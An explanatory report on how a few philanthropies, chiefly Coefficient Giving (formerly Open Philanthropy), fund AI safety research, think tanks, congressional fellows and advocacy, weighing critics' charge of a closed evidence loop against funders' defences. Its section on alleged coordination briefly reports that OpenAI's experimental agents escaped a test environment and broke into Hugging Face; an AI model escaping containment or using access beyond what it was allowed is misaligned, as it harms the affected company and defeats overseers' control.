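# Shared philanthropic funding of AI safety evidence and AI policy advocacy

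## The donors, the researchers and the advocates they pay

AI safety research studies how to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm through accidents, misuse or the pursuit of unintended goals. Most of the field's philanthropic money comes from a few wealthy donors, some of whom also fund groups that lobby governments to act on AI risk. The largest of these is Coefficient Giving, a San Francisco grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until November 2025 and funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Over about ten years, it has supported researchers who test AI models, think tanks that write policy papers, training for future officials and advocacy groups in Washington. Critics say that the funder, researchers, policy writers and advocates support one another's claims with no outside check.

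### Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures

Coefficient Giving began as a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and Good Ventures, the foundation that Tuna and Moskovitz started in 2011. It became a separate organisation in June 2017 (GiveWell 2017, *The Relationship Between GiveWell and Coefficient Giving*). Its staff look for recipients, investigate them and recommend grants. Good Ventures usually pays, but other donors can pay instead. For example, applicants to an open call on AI policy could receive money from Good Ventures or from any of more than 20 other philanthropists who had asked to hear about such grants (*Announcing Open Philanthropy's AI governance and policy RFP*).

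Good Ventures remains by far the biggest of these donors. Alexander Berger reported in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that the organisation directed over $1 billion in 2025, of which a little over $200 million came from donors other than Good Ventures. AI is one of about a dozen causes it funds, alongside malaria, lead poisoning, housing and farm animal welfare.

Estimates of the donor's AI funding depend on who is counting and what they include. In October 2023 the journalist Louise Matsakis put the total so far at more than $330 million in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*. The best recent figures come from the donor itself. In September 2026 the head of its AI and biosecurity grantmaking wrote, in Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, that it had committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025,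 and was on track for over $1 billion in 2026, including $352 million in August alone. Those figures cover technical safety research, security and "fieldbuilding" (training and recruiting people), so they may leave out grants for policy work. Adding the 2024 and 2025 commitments to the 2023 total gives about $850 million up to the end of 2025. This is probably too low because of the possible omission of policy grants and because it misses the last weeks of 2023. Even so, funding in 2026 looks likely to exceed that of all earlier years combined.

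The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest on the Effective Altruism Forum for people who seek or give money in the field, gives an outside estimate of $400 million for 2025, the sum of 226 public grants from two of Coefficient Giving's funds. Many of the bulletin's other figures are also estimates, and some money appears twice where one donor gives through another.

| Donor | AI safety giving, 2025 | Expected, 2026 |
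|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400M | $1B |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $350M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $30M |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M |

Coefficient Giving supplied about 72% of the philanthropic money in the bulletin's list for 2025, counting the smaller funds. If the expected figures hold, its share will fall to roughly 56% in 2026, mostly because funding from Longview and the OpenAI Foundation will grow quickly.

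Longview Philanthropy, which the barrister Natalie Cargill founded in 2018, advises rich donors on where to give and runs a few funds of its own. The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, whose stated priorities include speed limits on AI development, liability laws and off-switches. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that MIT professor Max Tegmark co-founded, both receives and makes grants. Elon Musk gave it $10 million in 2015, according to Campos and Schiff's history of the field in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*.

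Open Philanthropy has funded two of the other donors. It gave the Future of Life Institute $1.2 million in August 2015, according to Longterm Wiki's grants database entry *Future of Life Institute — Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction*. It also gave Longview general operating support in Longview's early days, as Coefficient Giving (2025) noted when it announced its new name. So a second donor on a grantee's list of supporters is weaker evidence of independent backing than it looks.

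### Why one donor came to dominate

Timing explains much of this shared funding. Before 2015, a few private donors supported a tiny field built around two organisations, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Holden Karnofsky, who then led Open Philanthropy, started its AI risk programme in 2016, and according to Campos and Schiff it quickly became the sector's main grantmaker. Berger recalls in his Coefficient Giving letter that very few philanthropists took the subject seriously, so the money went to training schemes and young research centres. For example, a $250,000 grant in 2019 went to a student side project whose first cohort had five fellows. That project became MATS, which now trains around 100 people per cohort and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security.

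The donor ranks causes by importance, tractability and neglectedness, which means how little money others already give. A funder that follows this rule tends to become the largest funder of the causes it picks, because it prefers those that others aren't funding. The donor also argues that companies in a race underinvest in safety, since they collect the gains from faster progress while others bear much of the risk, and that governments act late. Berger told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that organisations such as Redwood Research, which studies how to control untrustworthy AI systems, "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support".

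### The path from donor to lawmaker

Funders make both general support grants, which the recipient may spend as it sees fit, and project grants, which pay for one stated piece of work. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological threats, has received both. In November 2024, Open Philanthropy announced $4 million in general support over three years (*SecureBio — General Support*). The following March, SecureBio received $37,000 to measure how well a group of experts, working together, does on its Virology Capabilities Test, according to Good Ventures' *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements*. Policy writers can cite the experts' result as a baseline for an AI model's score, and the general support keeps the organisation that produces such figures running.

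Think tanks then turn findings into advice. RAND, the American research institute, received $5.5 million in April 2023 for its president, Jason Matheny, to spend at his discretion. He used it for a technology policy training programme and a research fund meant to help produce information that policymakers need, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research*. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* records another $10.5 million on the same terms in October 2023. Matheny put a later gift of $6 million into a centre for technology and security policy, according to Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation Technology and Security Policy Center*, bringing the total to $22 million. Tallinn's fund gave the same centre $1 million in 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *General support of Technology and Security Policy Center*.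 Open Philanthropy's *Safe AI Forum Operating Expenses* lists $2.5 million in general support for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group with its roots in Oxford, and $1,167,513 for the Safe AI Forum's own policy work.

American tax law determines much of what a group can do at the advocacy stage. A 501(c)(3) organisation is a charity and may lobby only within limits. A 501(c)(4) organisation, an advocacy or "social welfare" group, may lobby freely and need not name its donors publicly. Private foundations may not earmark grants for lobbying, though they may give general support to a charity that does some. A separate vehicle, the Open Philanthropy Action Fund, gives to both types of organisation, and recipients may use the money for lobbying, according to Grantable's directory page *Open Philanthropy Action Fund*.

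Some organisations do both research and advocacy. The Center for AI Safety publishes research and in 2023 organised a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI. It received money from Open Philanthropy and registered its first federal lobbyist that autumn, Matsakis reported. Open Philanthropy's *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness* lists a $2.32 million grant to Global Shield titled "Global Catastrophic Risks Advocacy", which the donor files under AI risk.

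Finally, the funding reaches people who draft laws. Open Philanthropy reported in *Stanford University Biosecurity Workshop* that it granted $198,000 for an educational workshop that congressional staffers attended. It was also the first funder of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which pays for technology fellows in Congress. Remco Zwetsloot, who runs Horizon, has said that it now operates independently of the donor and does not direct fellows to particular offices.

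So the same donor is present at all five stages: donor, study, policy paper, advocacy group, and lawmaker or staff member. Grant pages cannot establish whether any one claim has passed through all five. That requires a citation trail, the chain of references from a policy claim back to the experiment or judgement it rests on.

### What Open Philanthropy said it was doing

Open Philanthropy publicly described its plan around the end of 2020 in *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*. It said it wanted to support research on how to govern AI and also "practice and influence", by which it meant raising the odds that companies and governments adopt good ideas.

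Open Philanthropy described an episode from the end of the Cold War as a success to emulate. In 1991, as the Soviet Union broke up, the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations paid for a task force on the fate of Soviet nuclear weapons. Ash Carter, who co-wrote its report and later became US defence secretary, presented the findings to Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar at a meeting that Carnegie's president had arranged. Carter then stayed to draft a bill with the senators' aides. It became law within weeks, and the programme it created had dismantled or eliminated more than 7,600 warheads by 2013. Open Philanthropy added that it was not suggesting that AI risks resemble loose warheads or that arms control for AI was urgent.

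The stated reason for paying researchers first was doubt about what to ask for. Open Philanthropy cared about "transformative AI", software with at least as much effect on the world as the Industrial Revolution, and it did not know which policies would make such software safer. Tighter regulation in the US and Europe might reduce the danger, or might hand the lead to countries with lower standards. The donor called this "sign uncertainty", and showed with a small calculation why it matters. Suppose a $1 million grant has a 60% chance of doing nothing and a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit. The expected benefit is

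0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 100 = 40 units,

or $25,000 per unit. Now suppose instead that the chance of doing nothing is 40%, with a 20% chance of 100 units of harm and the same 40% chance of benefit:

0.4 × 0 + 0.2 × (−100) + 0.4 × 100 = 20 units.

Each unit now costs $50,000, although the grant is still twice as likely to help as to harm. A funder that bets on rare big successes can tolerate many grants that achieve nothing, but grants that backfire set it back much more.

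Advocacy should therefore wait until the funder is fairly sure of the direction, which is roughly the order Open Philanthropy described. It would first pay for research to learn which goals were worth pursuing, then for "research and advocacy" behind goals it had "come to think" would help. Its example was better methods for gaining high assurance in advanced AI systems, and wider awareness of how hard that is. It also paid for training and for advice to governments. At that point it had no concrete list of goals because its views were still changing.

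The account shows a donor that held off from a fixed legislative programme and gave its reasons in public. But the donor also decided when the evidence was good enough to justify advocacy, and it had paid for much of that evidence.

Its appendix listed 37 grants from 2015 to 2020, with 22 rated as more than 90% focused on AI governance. Recipients included GovAI, the Center for a New American Security, the World Economic Forum and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group.

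### Money, staff and beliefs

People who say that AI safety groups are "connected" can mean different things, of which shared money is the easiest to trace. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a Washington think tank, began publishing in 2023 with funding from Rethink Priorities, which had received $2.7 million from Open Philanthropy the year before to study AI governance. Because Rethink Priorities was the intermediary, Open Philanthropy's name did not appear on the first line of the accounts.

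Staff also move between the funded organizations. Before RAND, Matheny led Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which Open Philanthropy launched in 2019 with $55 million over five years, according to Granted AI's copy of the grant page. Luke Muehlhauser investigated that grant for Open Philanthropy and recommended both of the 2023 gifts to RAND. Berger mentions in his 2026 letter that his wife joined MATS, a grantee, as a research manager. He also told Smith that regulators could later hire the kind of technical experts whom philanthropy supports. He meant this as a benefit, and it may be one, but those experts would also bring their training and contacts to the regulator.

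Groups can share beliefs without sharing funders or staff. Many people in the field come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible, or from the online "rationalist" community that grew up around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Campos and Schiff think this common culture shaped the sector from the start, and they cite a criticism of AI safety as a "near-monoculture". Eric Gastfriend, for example, co-founded an effective altruism student group at Harvard and later set up Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI policy group, which he told Matsakis he was funding entirely by himself. An audit of Open Philanthropy's grants would have missed him in 2023, though Matsakis considered his group part of the same broad tradition as the grantees.

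Donors also fund groups that may not share their beliefs. Open Philanthropy said in 2020 that it would fund useful work whether or not the grantee had any interest in transformative AI, and grantees such as the World Economic Forum and the Electronic Frontier Foundation do not appear to be part of the effective altruism movement. A grant is therefore poor evidence of what its recipient believes. If a think tank replaced its donor with another from the same movement, that would end the financial tie but do little to change any shared beliefs.

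## The critics' case that the evidence runs in a closed loop

A lawmaker might read a think tank's paper on AI risk, meet an advocacy group, ask a technology fellow about both, and conclude that three sources agree. If one donor pays for all three and they all rely on the same study, the lawmaker has heard from only one source. Critics of AI safety philanthropy think this happens often. They include a Republican senator, House members of both parties, journalists and some people who work on AI safety, though their complaints differ.

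### The argument in steps

No single critic has set out the whole argument, but their complaints fit together:

1. One donor supplies most of the philanthropic money for work on AI risk.
2. That donor already believed that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and it chooses which people and questions to fund.
3. The researchers it chooses mostly cite one another, so their findings are "self-referential".
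4. The same donor supports think tanks and advocates who take those findings to lawmakers, and it helps to pay some of the staff who advise the lawmakers.
5. A finding can therefore reach lawmakers without a check by anyone outside this "powerful influence network".

Critics conclude that lawmakers receive the donor's belief presented as evidence, and that the number of groups repeating a claim is a poor guide to whether it is true. House members used the term "self-referential" in a 2023 letter, and "powerful influence network" comes from Politico's reporting that year.

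The donor's staff concede much of this in Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025). They say that Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures provide "a concentrated share" of the field's philanthropic funding. They also say that theoretical arguments had convinced them of the risk, and that empirical evidence increasingly supports those arguments. They list grantees whose work governments use, such as Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends and that the British government has cited. The dispute is therefore mostly over steps 3 and 5, the claims about outside checking, rather than the donor's share, its starting belief or the reach of its grantees.

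One passage in the same post illustrates the critics' concern. The staff cite a survey in which experts and skilled forecasters estimated that the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic would rise fivefold by 2028 if an AI system matched top virologists on certain troubleshooting tests. The description fits a 2025 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, which used SecureBio's virology test. SecureBio is a grantee, and The Stanford Review, a student newspaper, reports that Coefficient Giving supplies most of the institute's money. If this is the right survey and the report is correct, the donor was using one grantee's survey about another grantee's test to persuade other philanthropists to give. The forecast could still be right, and the staff also cite evidence from a company that is not a grantee. OpenAI itself judged that its GPT-5 model had reached the company's "High" risk level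 for biological and chemical misuse.

House members made the most direct complaint about missing checks. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI had set up an AI Safety Institute at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for technical standards, and the institute was going to fund outside research. On 14 December, three Democrats (Zoe Lofgren, Haley Stevens and Valerie Foushee) and three Republicans (Frank Lucas, Mike Collins and Jay Obernolte) on the House Science Committee wrote to NIST's director about how to award the money.

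Science Committee leaders wrote that findings in the AI safety community were "often self-referential" and lacked the quality that comes from revision after expert criticism, according to *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (Office of Valerie Foushee, 2023). They also saw "significant disagreement" in the field over its scope and definitions. They asked NIST for a briefing and wanted it to hold grant recipients to the same scientific standards as other federally supported researchers. They warned that good tests for successive generations of language models could take years to develop.

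The passages that Foushee's office published give no example of a self-referential paper and mention no donor. The complaint would be just as serious if the money had come from fifty foundations. It also carries little weight without a comparison to other AI research, because AI researchers of every kind post papers online before outside review, and some never submit them to a journal. The letter adds bipartisan support for step 3 but does not address the funding.

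Critics who do bring in the funding make at least four different accusations, and each needs its own kind of proof.

| Accusation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The donor gets the findings it wants | A changed or buried result, a condition in a grant, or different results from studies with other sponsors |
| One donor's taste produces a field that thinks alike | Good questions that nobody funds, or people with other money reaching other conclusions |
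| The donor pays the staff who receive the evidence | A policy that turned on a grantee's claim because a paid fellow or adviser promoted it |
| Someone coordinates the whole | Plans, messages or payments that connect the separate actions |

### Buying conclusions

Few critics say outright that Open Philanthropy buys results. In September 2024, Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, came close to making that accusation, but about the Biden administration. He wrote to RAND's president, Jason Matheny, that RAND "appears to be shifting its research" to support Biden's executive order (2024). His evidence was a RAND paper on AI and false information that recommended laws in case a later president cancelled the order. Critics of Open Philanthropy more often point to the 2023 papers on open AI models and biological weapons.

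Open Philanthropy probably did not control RAND directly, because Matheny could spend its gifts as he saw fit. But it did choose to fund him, and it explained its April 2023 gift by saying it was "impressed with Matheny's past work" at a federal research agency, at Georgetown and in the White House. A donor that gives to people whose judgement it already trusts has little need to ask for particular findings. RAND received a second, larger gift six months later and could reasonably hope for a third. That hope could make a researcher cautious without anyone at the foundation intending it.

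Critics would have to compare studies with different funders to show that shared funding affects results, and none of the politicians or journalists cited here has done so.

### One donor's taste

In a more careful version of the charge, everyone is honest. Researchers report what they believe, and the donor funds those whose beliefs seem sensible to it, but the donor and the researchers may all be making the same mistake.

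Suppose three research groups each have a 20% chance of wrongly reporting some danger. If their errors are independent, all three will be wrong 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If one shared assumption causes the error in all three, they will all be wrong 20% of the time. A lawmaker sees three groups agree either way, but their agreement is much weaker evidence in the second case.

Open Philanthropy has admitted that dependence on one funder is a problem. In 2024, Good Ventures withdrew from a few subjects that made up less than 5% of its yearly giving. It also declined to fund research on whether AI systems could have moral standing, which Open Philanthropy's staff had wanted to explore. Alexander Berger apologised to the grantees who lost money and called relying so heavily on one funder a "structural risk", especially in work on global catastrophes. He was talking mainly about the stability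 of grantees' income. But when a field relies on the two people behind Good Ventures for its income, their interests also affect which questions it can study. By October 2025, Good Ventures was again open to the research on AI's moral standing.

The staff go further in the 2025 post on the need for more funders, where they hope that other donors will "correct our blind spots". As an example, they say they were slow to act on their own view that technical safety research had become more valuable, while a smaller fund was already paying for some of it. They also say that some conservative groups that could do useful work on AI policy may not suit Good Ventures. This gap matters in a field that has to persuade Republican lawmakers, and it supports a complaint that people inside AI safety had already made about the donor's politics.

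These critics also say that the donor's circle expects people to check with others before speaking out, and is quicker to criticise action than inaction. They say Open Philanthropy steered talented people towards model testing and voluntary company commitments, and discouraged some who wanted to warn policymakers bluntly about losing control of AI, often because it thought them too inexperienced. In a 2023 Effective Altruism Forum discussion, *Politico article on Open Phil Horizon fellowship and EA*, a commenter cited Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development. Elmore had written that many effective altruist institutions would not fund public campaigns for a pause because they feared losing influence.

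Private discouragement leaves few records, and at least one of these critics had lost funding from the donor. Some of their examples can also be used against their case. One critic doubts that the 2023 statement on extinction risk would have appeared if its organisers had been close to Open Philanthropy, but the Center for AI Safety, which organised it, had received Open Philanthropy money.

Outsiders accuse the donor of promoting alarm about AI so that governments will regulate it, while insiders complain that it held back the people who were most alarmed. Both could be right if the donor liked quiet expert advice and disliked public campaigns. In that case, its preferences affected how people argued for regulation as well as which risks they studied.

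Adding more donors would help only if they made their own choices about grants. Open Philanthropy's staff also advise other donors on AI safety, and in 2025 they offered to build lists of grants for anyone giving at least $250,000 a year. A grantee could then report several donors who had all followed the same staff's advice. The staff also directed donors to Longview Philanthropy and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which choose grants independently, so their grants are better evidence of a second opinion.

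### Paying the people who receive the evidence

In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Lazzaro (2023) summarised the findings for Fortune in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, relied on Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young for AI legislation, and each of the three had a fellow working on AI or a closely related issue. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, whose fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked at the Departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security, and on the House Science and Senate Commerce committees.

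The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets nonprofits pay the salaries of fellows in Congress and the federal government. Lazzaro nonetheless called the donor's influence covert and said many of Politico's sources saw a conflict of interest.

Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, replied that Horizon was a separate organisation. He denied that Open Philanthropy had any say in screening, training or placing fellows, according to *Big Money AI Tech Network Has Tentacles Throughout Washington*, an article in the conservative magazine The New American. But he confirmed that Horizon's founders had started the fellowship as paid consultants to Open Philanthropy, an arrangement that lasted until they could set up a legal entity and pay the fellows themselves.

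Horizon's stated aim is to give government more people who understand new technology. Placements last one or two years, and most of the early fellows had backgrounds in AI or biotechnology, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?*. The effect could last much longer than a placement. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a page recommending the group to donors, reports that every fellow who finished the programme stayed in policy or public service, which both the donor's critics and its admirers can cite.

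It is harder to establish what the fellows advised. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* renewed the charge and noted that fellows had sometimes worked on policies that matter to effective altruists. The article describes the movement's support for limits on selling advanced chips to China, but those limits also have many supporters whose only concern is China's military. Showing that a fellow made a difference would require finding a decision that the office would otherwise have made differently.

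The House letter is a small piece of evidence against the charge. In October 2023, Politico found that a fellow whose salary the donor paid was working at the House Science Committee. Two months later, the committee's leaders from both parties publicly criticised AI safety research. If the donor hoped that funding the fellow would make the committee trust that research, it failed there.

RAND's part in the executive order is the better-documented case. The order made developers of powerful AI models report their training and safety tests to the government. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023) recounts a December 2023 Politico report that RAND had played a key role in drafting the order. Cruz repeated the report in his letter to Matheny and added that RAND staff had sent the White House "substantial" written drafts, particularly for the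 section that contains the reporting rules. He also noted that the order included all six recommendations that Jeff Alstott, who ran RAND's Center for Technology and Security Policy, had made to a Senate subcommittee in September 2023.

A RAND spokesperson described the contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions. In another reply, spokesman Jeffrey Hiday said that RAND exists to research important topics and share what it finds. RAND did not deny helping in either reply, and days before Biden signed the executive order, Matheny had said that it helped.

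It is less clear how much the donor's money contributed. The $16 million Cruz cited matches the two 2023 gifts combined. Biden signed the order on 30 October, so the October gift probably came too late to pay for much of the drafting. The April gift could have paid for some of it, since part went to research for policymakers. But Matheny had worked in the White House, and officials there had reason to call him regardless of who funded RAND. The records Cruz demanded would help settle this. He asked for the names of everyone at RAND who had worked on the order, and of everyone there who had taken pay from another organisation since January 2021.

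Cruz wrongly called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm" of AI companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. Its money comes mainly from Moskovitz and Tuna. Cruz's point about overlapping positions is stronger. Matheny sat on Horizon's board while Horizon placed fellows at RAND, and the same donor was supporting both organizations. When Biden signed the order, Matheny was also one of the five trustees who help oversee Anthropic, a company the reporting rules would affect.

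Critics also disagree about how the funding affected policy. Politico's sources feared that attention to long-term risks would divert Congress from immediate rules on technology companies, while Cruz thought it had produced too many rules. They agree that the outcome suits large AI companies, but a grant record can't show whether either is right about the effect.

### The charge of coordination

In October 2026, the Stanford Review made the most ambitious accusation, alleging a "premeditated effort" by effective altruists to win public support for a government-ordered slowdown of AI. It based this claim on events after OpenAI's experimental agents escaped a test environment in July and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

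In the critics' account, two congressmen introduced AI bills on 23 July, two days after the companies disclosed the incident. On 28 July, 1,300 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the government to slow automated AI development. METR, which tests AI models, and Redwood Research published a 91-page investigation on 26 August. About two weeks later, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the company and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for a slower pace, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI endorsed it within hours.

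The writers support their accusation with links of very different kinds.

| Who | Link that the writers cite | Kind of link |
|---|---|---|
| Encode AI, which helped organise the open letter | Money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute | Grants |
| Guidelight AI Standards, which also helped | Its leaders' past jobs, including one at Longview, a conference talk and political donations | Careers and personal giving |
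| Redwood Research | Money from Coefficient Giving and other donors in the field | Grants |
| METR | Its founder's student society and forum account, and its start inside another AI safety group | Acquaintance and history |
| The investigation's named authors | Past work at Coefficient Giving or at groups it funds | Careers |
| The two congressmen, Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte | Campaign donations from Anthropic | Company money |
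| Coxon | A newspaper interview and quick reposts by allies | Timing |

Only two of the seven rows contain grants to a group that took part in the events, and only Redwood's row includes a direct grant from Coefficient Giving. The other rows mostly list past jobs, acquaintances and shared membership of a movement. One of the past jobs was at the Roots of Progress Institute, which promotes technological progress and is an unlikely place to find people who want to slow AI down. The critics also name Jaan Tallinn as the leader of the Future of Life Institute. He is one of its founders, but Max Tegmark has long been its president.

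Links like these are weak evidence of a plan because they would exist without one. Suppose a reader starts with a 10% suspicion that the groups secretly coordinated. Groups that coordinated would certainly have such ties. But a few donors fund most of the field, so suppose that 90% of groups that didn't coordinate would have them as well. Finding the ties should then raise the suspicion only to

0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.90) ≈ 11%.

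A message asking METR to time its report to suit the campaign would be much stronger evidence. If half of all coordinating groups left such a message behind, and 1% of the others had something that looked like one, finding it would raise the suspicion to

(0.10 × 0.50) / (0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.01) ≈ 85%.

The writers produce nothing of that kind. They cite no plan, instruction or grant condition.

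A simpler explanation for some of the timing is that lawmakers and advocates respond to dramatic events, and can do so quickly when they have a proposal ready. Obernolte introduced an amended version of the FRONTIER Act, so a text already existed. He had also signed the 2023 letter complaining about self-referential AI safety research, so he is unlikely to be a follower of that community. Effective altruist funders also would have had no obvious way to get endorsements from the chief executives of three rival companies.

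Coxon's resignation is the best evidence of planning. The Wall Street Journal published its interview with him 18 minutes before he posted his thread on X. His account was less than a week old and had no followers, yet three accounts reposted the thread within 15 minutes, including those of Nathan Calvin, Encode AI's general counsel, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote a well-known scenario about AI disaster. Coxon plainly arranged the interview beforehand, and he or someone else may well have told the others to expect the thread. They could also have seen the Journal's story, which had been out for up to 33 minutes. At most, this shows that a few people prepared one announcement. It doesn't connect them to METR's investigation or to the bills.

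Some of the coordination was public and routine for advocacy groups, such as the "organizational support" that Guidelight and Encode gave the open letter. The more serious allegation is that the technical investigation was part of the campaign. To support it, critics would need evidence such as drafts of the investigation's conclusions from before the incident, messages between funders and investigators about when to publish, or a payment that depended on the findings. Without such evidence, the record fits a simpler explanation, that independent investigators published a report and advocates who already wanted a slowdown used it.

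## The defence by funders and grantees

Defenders accept the critics' point that the donor's grantees share its worries about AI, but say this proves little because many of them were worried long before anyone paid them. They add that grantees are free to disagree with the donor, that the donor turns away many advocates, and that other philanthropists and the AI industry fund political work too.

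David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump, has recently called groups with ties to effective altruism part of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that pushes for tougher AI rules. Zachary Robinson, head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, said people sometimes misinterpret the movement because its ideas are "just strange enough", according to AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026). That reply is mostly about the movement's image. Most of the arguments about evidence come from Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, who in late 2024 published a long list of what people got wrong about its AI grants.

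### Belief before money

A donor that wants to reduce the risks from AI will look for people who already take them seriously, much as a malaria charity hires people who think malaria is worth fighting. The donor and its grantees then agree because the donor chose people who shared its view. A grant can't have caused a belief that the researcher held before receiving it.

Some of the dates support this defence. Muehlhauser has written that since 2010 he has thought that if anyone built superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) under anything close to current conditions, everyone would probably die or lose control of their future. He says he is less sure once he gives weight to the many people who disagree. Open Philanthropy started its AI programme six years after he formed that view, and the two organisations at the centre of the early field also predate the programme.

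Some of the best evidence for this defence comes from its critics. The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* reports that Page Hedley, a leader of Guidelight AI Standards, opened an Effective Altruism Forum account in 2015 and gave a talk at one of the movement's conferences in 2016. Hedley became a director at Longview Philanthropy in 2024, about nine years after opening the account.

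The argument works less well for newcomers. Muehlhauser wrote that most of Open Philanthropy's AI money had gone to developing talent and producing basic knowledge. A graduate who enters the field through a paid fellowship may form an opinion there, among people who mostly share the donor's. But people who apply for AI safety fellowships are presumably already worried about AI. Researchers could test this by asking applicants how likely they think an AI catastrophe is, asking again a year later, and comparing those who got a place with those who didn't.

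Choosing people can also change what lawmakers see without changing anybody's mind. Suppose 100 researchers study AI. Thirty think it could cause a catastrophe and 70 doubt it. A donor funds 20 of them, 18 who are worried and two who aren't. Each funded researcher writes five papers a year, and each of the others writes one. The worried researchers then produce

18 × 5 + 12 × 1 = 102 papers

out of a total of

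20 × 5 + 80 × 1 = 180 papers.

That is 57% of the papers from 30% of the researchers. If the donor had instead funded six worried researchers and 14 doubters, the worried group would have written 54 of the 180 papers, or 30%.

Muehlhauser replied that Open Philanthropy had supported hundreds of people who disagreed with it about the basic premises of its work on global catastrophes, including some who doubt that AI poses risks on that scale. In a newsletter, Open Philanthropy named one prominent sceptic as a grantee, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote *AI Snake Oil*.

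He gave no total, so "hundreds" means little. He also gave no sums, so it isn't clear how much of the money reached the doubters. It would be odd to demand that a charity fund believers and doubters in proportion to their numbers, and probably no charity does. But if the donor is entitled to pick people who share its concerns, the number of papers or groups that agree with the donor gives a lawmaker very little evidence of what researchers in general think.

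### What grantees can say about their freedom

Even a researcher who agreed with the donor at the start may later doubt the donor's views. The donor's defenders say that such a researcher could speak up.

According to Muehlhauser, Open Philanthropy's AI staff spent almost no time pushing particular policies. They funded a wide range of people to develop and debate policy ideas, some of whom campaigned for nearly opposite things. He thought it normal for grantees to disagree with the donor, even on major points. Grantees such as Horizon's Remco Zwetsloot have said similar things, and RAND's president chose how to spend the gifts he received.

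What grantees do is better evidence than what they say, because their actions can put their own interests at risk. In April 2026, Transformer, a publication about AI policy, criticised Public First Action, a group that campaigns for stricter AI rules, for hiding some of its donors. *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* described the group as a "dark money" vehicle that had passed at least $5.5 million from unnamed people to election committees. A month earlier, Transformer had disclosed in *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* that Coefficient Giving was its primary funder. Transformer therefore publicly criticised a group on its funder's side of the debate about regulation, but it did not criticise the funder itself, which would have been a harder test.

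Muehlhauser also posted a list of staff and grantees who had criticised leading AI companies, since some readers doubted that this happened much. A colleague had collected whichever examples were easy to find. Another commenter soon questioned some of the names, and Muehlhauser agreed that two were journalists at Future Perfect, a section of the news site Vox that Open Philanthropy had never funded. Even an accurate list would not have shown that grantees were willing to disagree with Open Philanthropy, because many people there also thought AI companies were reckless.

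If a grantee says the funder never set its topics, that is decent evidence that nobody gave an instruction, since colleagues would know if it were false, but weak evidence that the funder had no influence, for reasons Open Philanthropy itself has given. *Managing Funder-Grantee Dynamics Responsibly*, an early Open Philanthropy post, concedes that people who hope for grants often fear that criticism could cost them the money. It also describes staff mentioning in passing that some activity might be a good idea. Occasionally, the grantee then returns with a major proposal to do it, despite knowing the subject better and having good reasons to think the idea is bad.

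A grantee in that position could truthfully say the funder never set a topic. Open Philanthropy advised its staff to say clearly when a remark was only a passing thought and to tell grantees that it would defer to their judgement. It admitted it was "far from having a fully developed approach".

Current grantees can testify about their grants, but people who failed to get one, or who picked a safer subject before applying, seldom appear in the record. Grantees also usually want another grant, so one who felt pressure would probably give a reporter the same answer as one who didn't.

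Anonymous surveys run by outsiders deal with some of this. The Hewlett Foundation has regularly commissioned one since 2003 from the Center for Effective Philanthropy, which hides respondents' identities and compares the results with those of other foundations. Such surveys can reveal problems that praise from a few named grantees would not. Trump Foundation's *Memo of Key Findings and Recommendations* (2022), written for an Israeli education funder with no link to Donald Trump, reports that grantees felt unusually high and growing pressure to change their own priorities to get its money.

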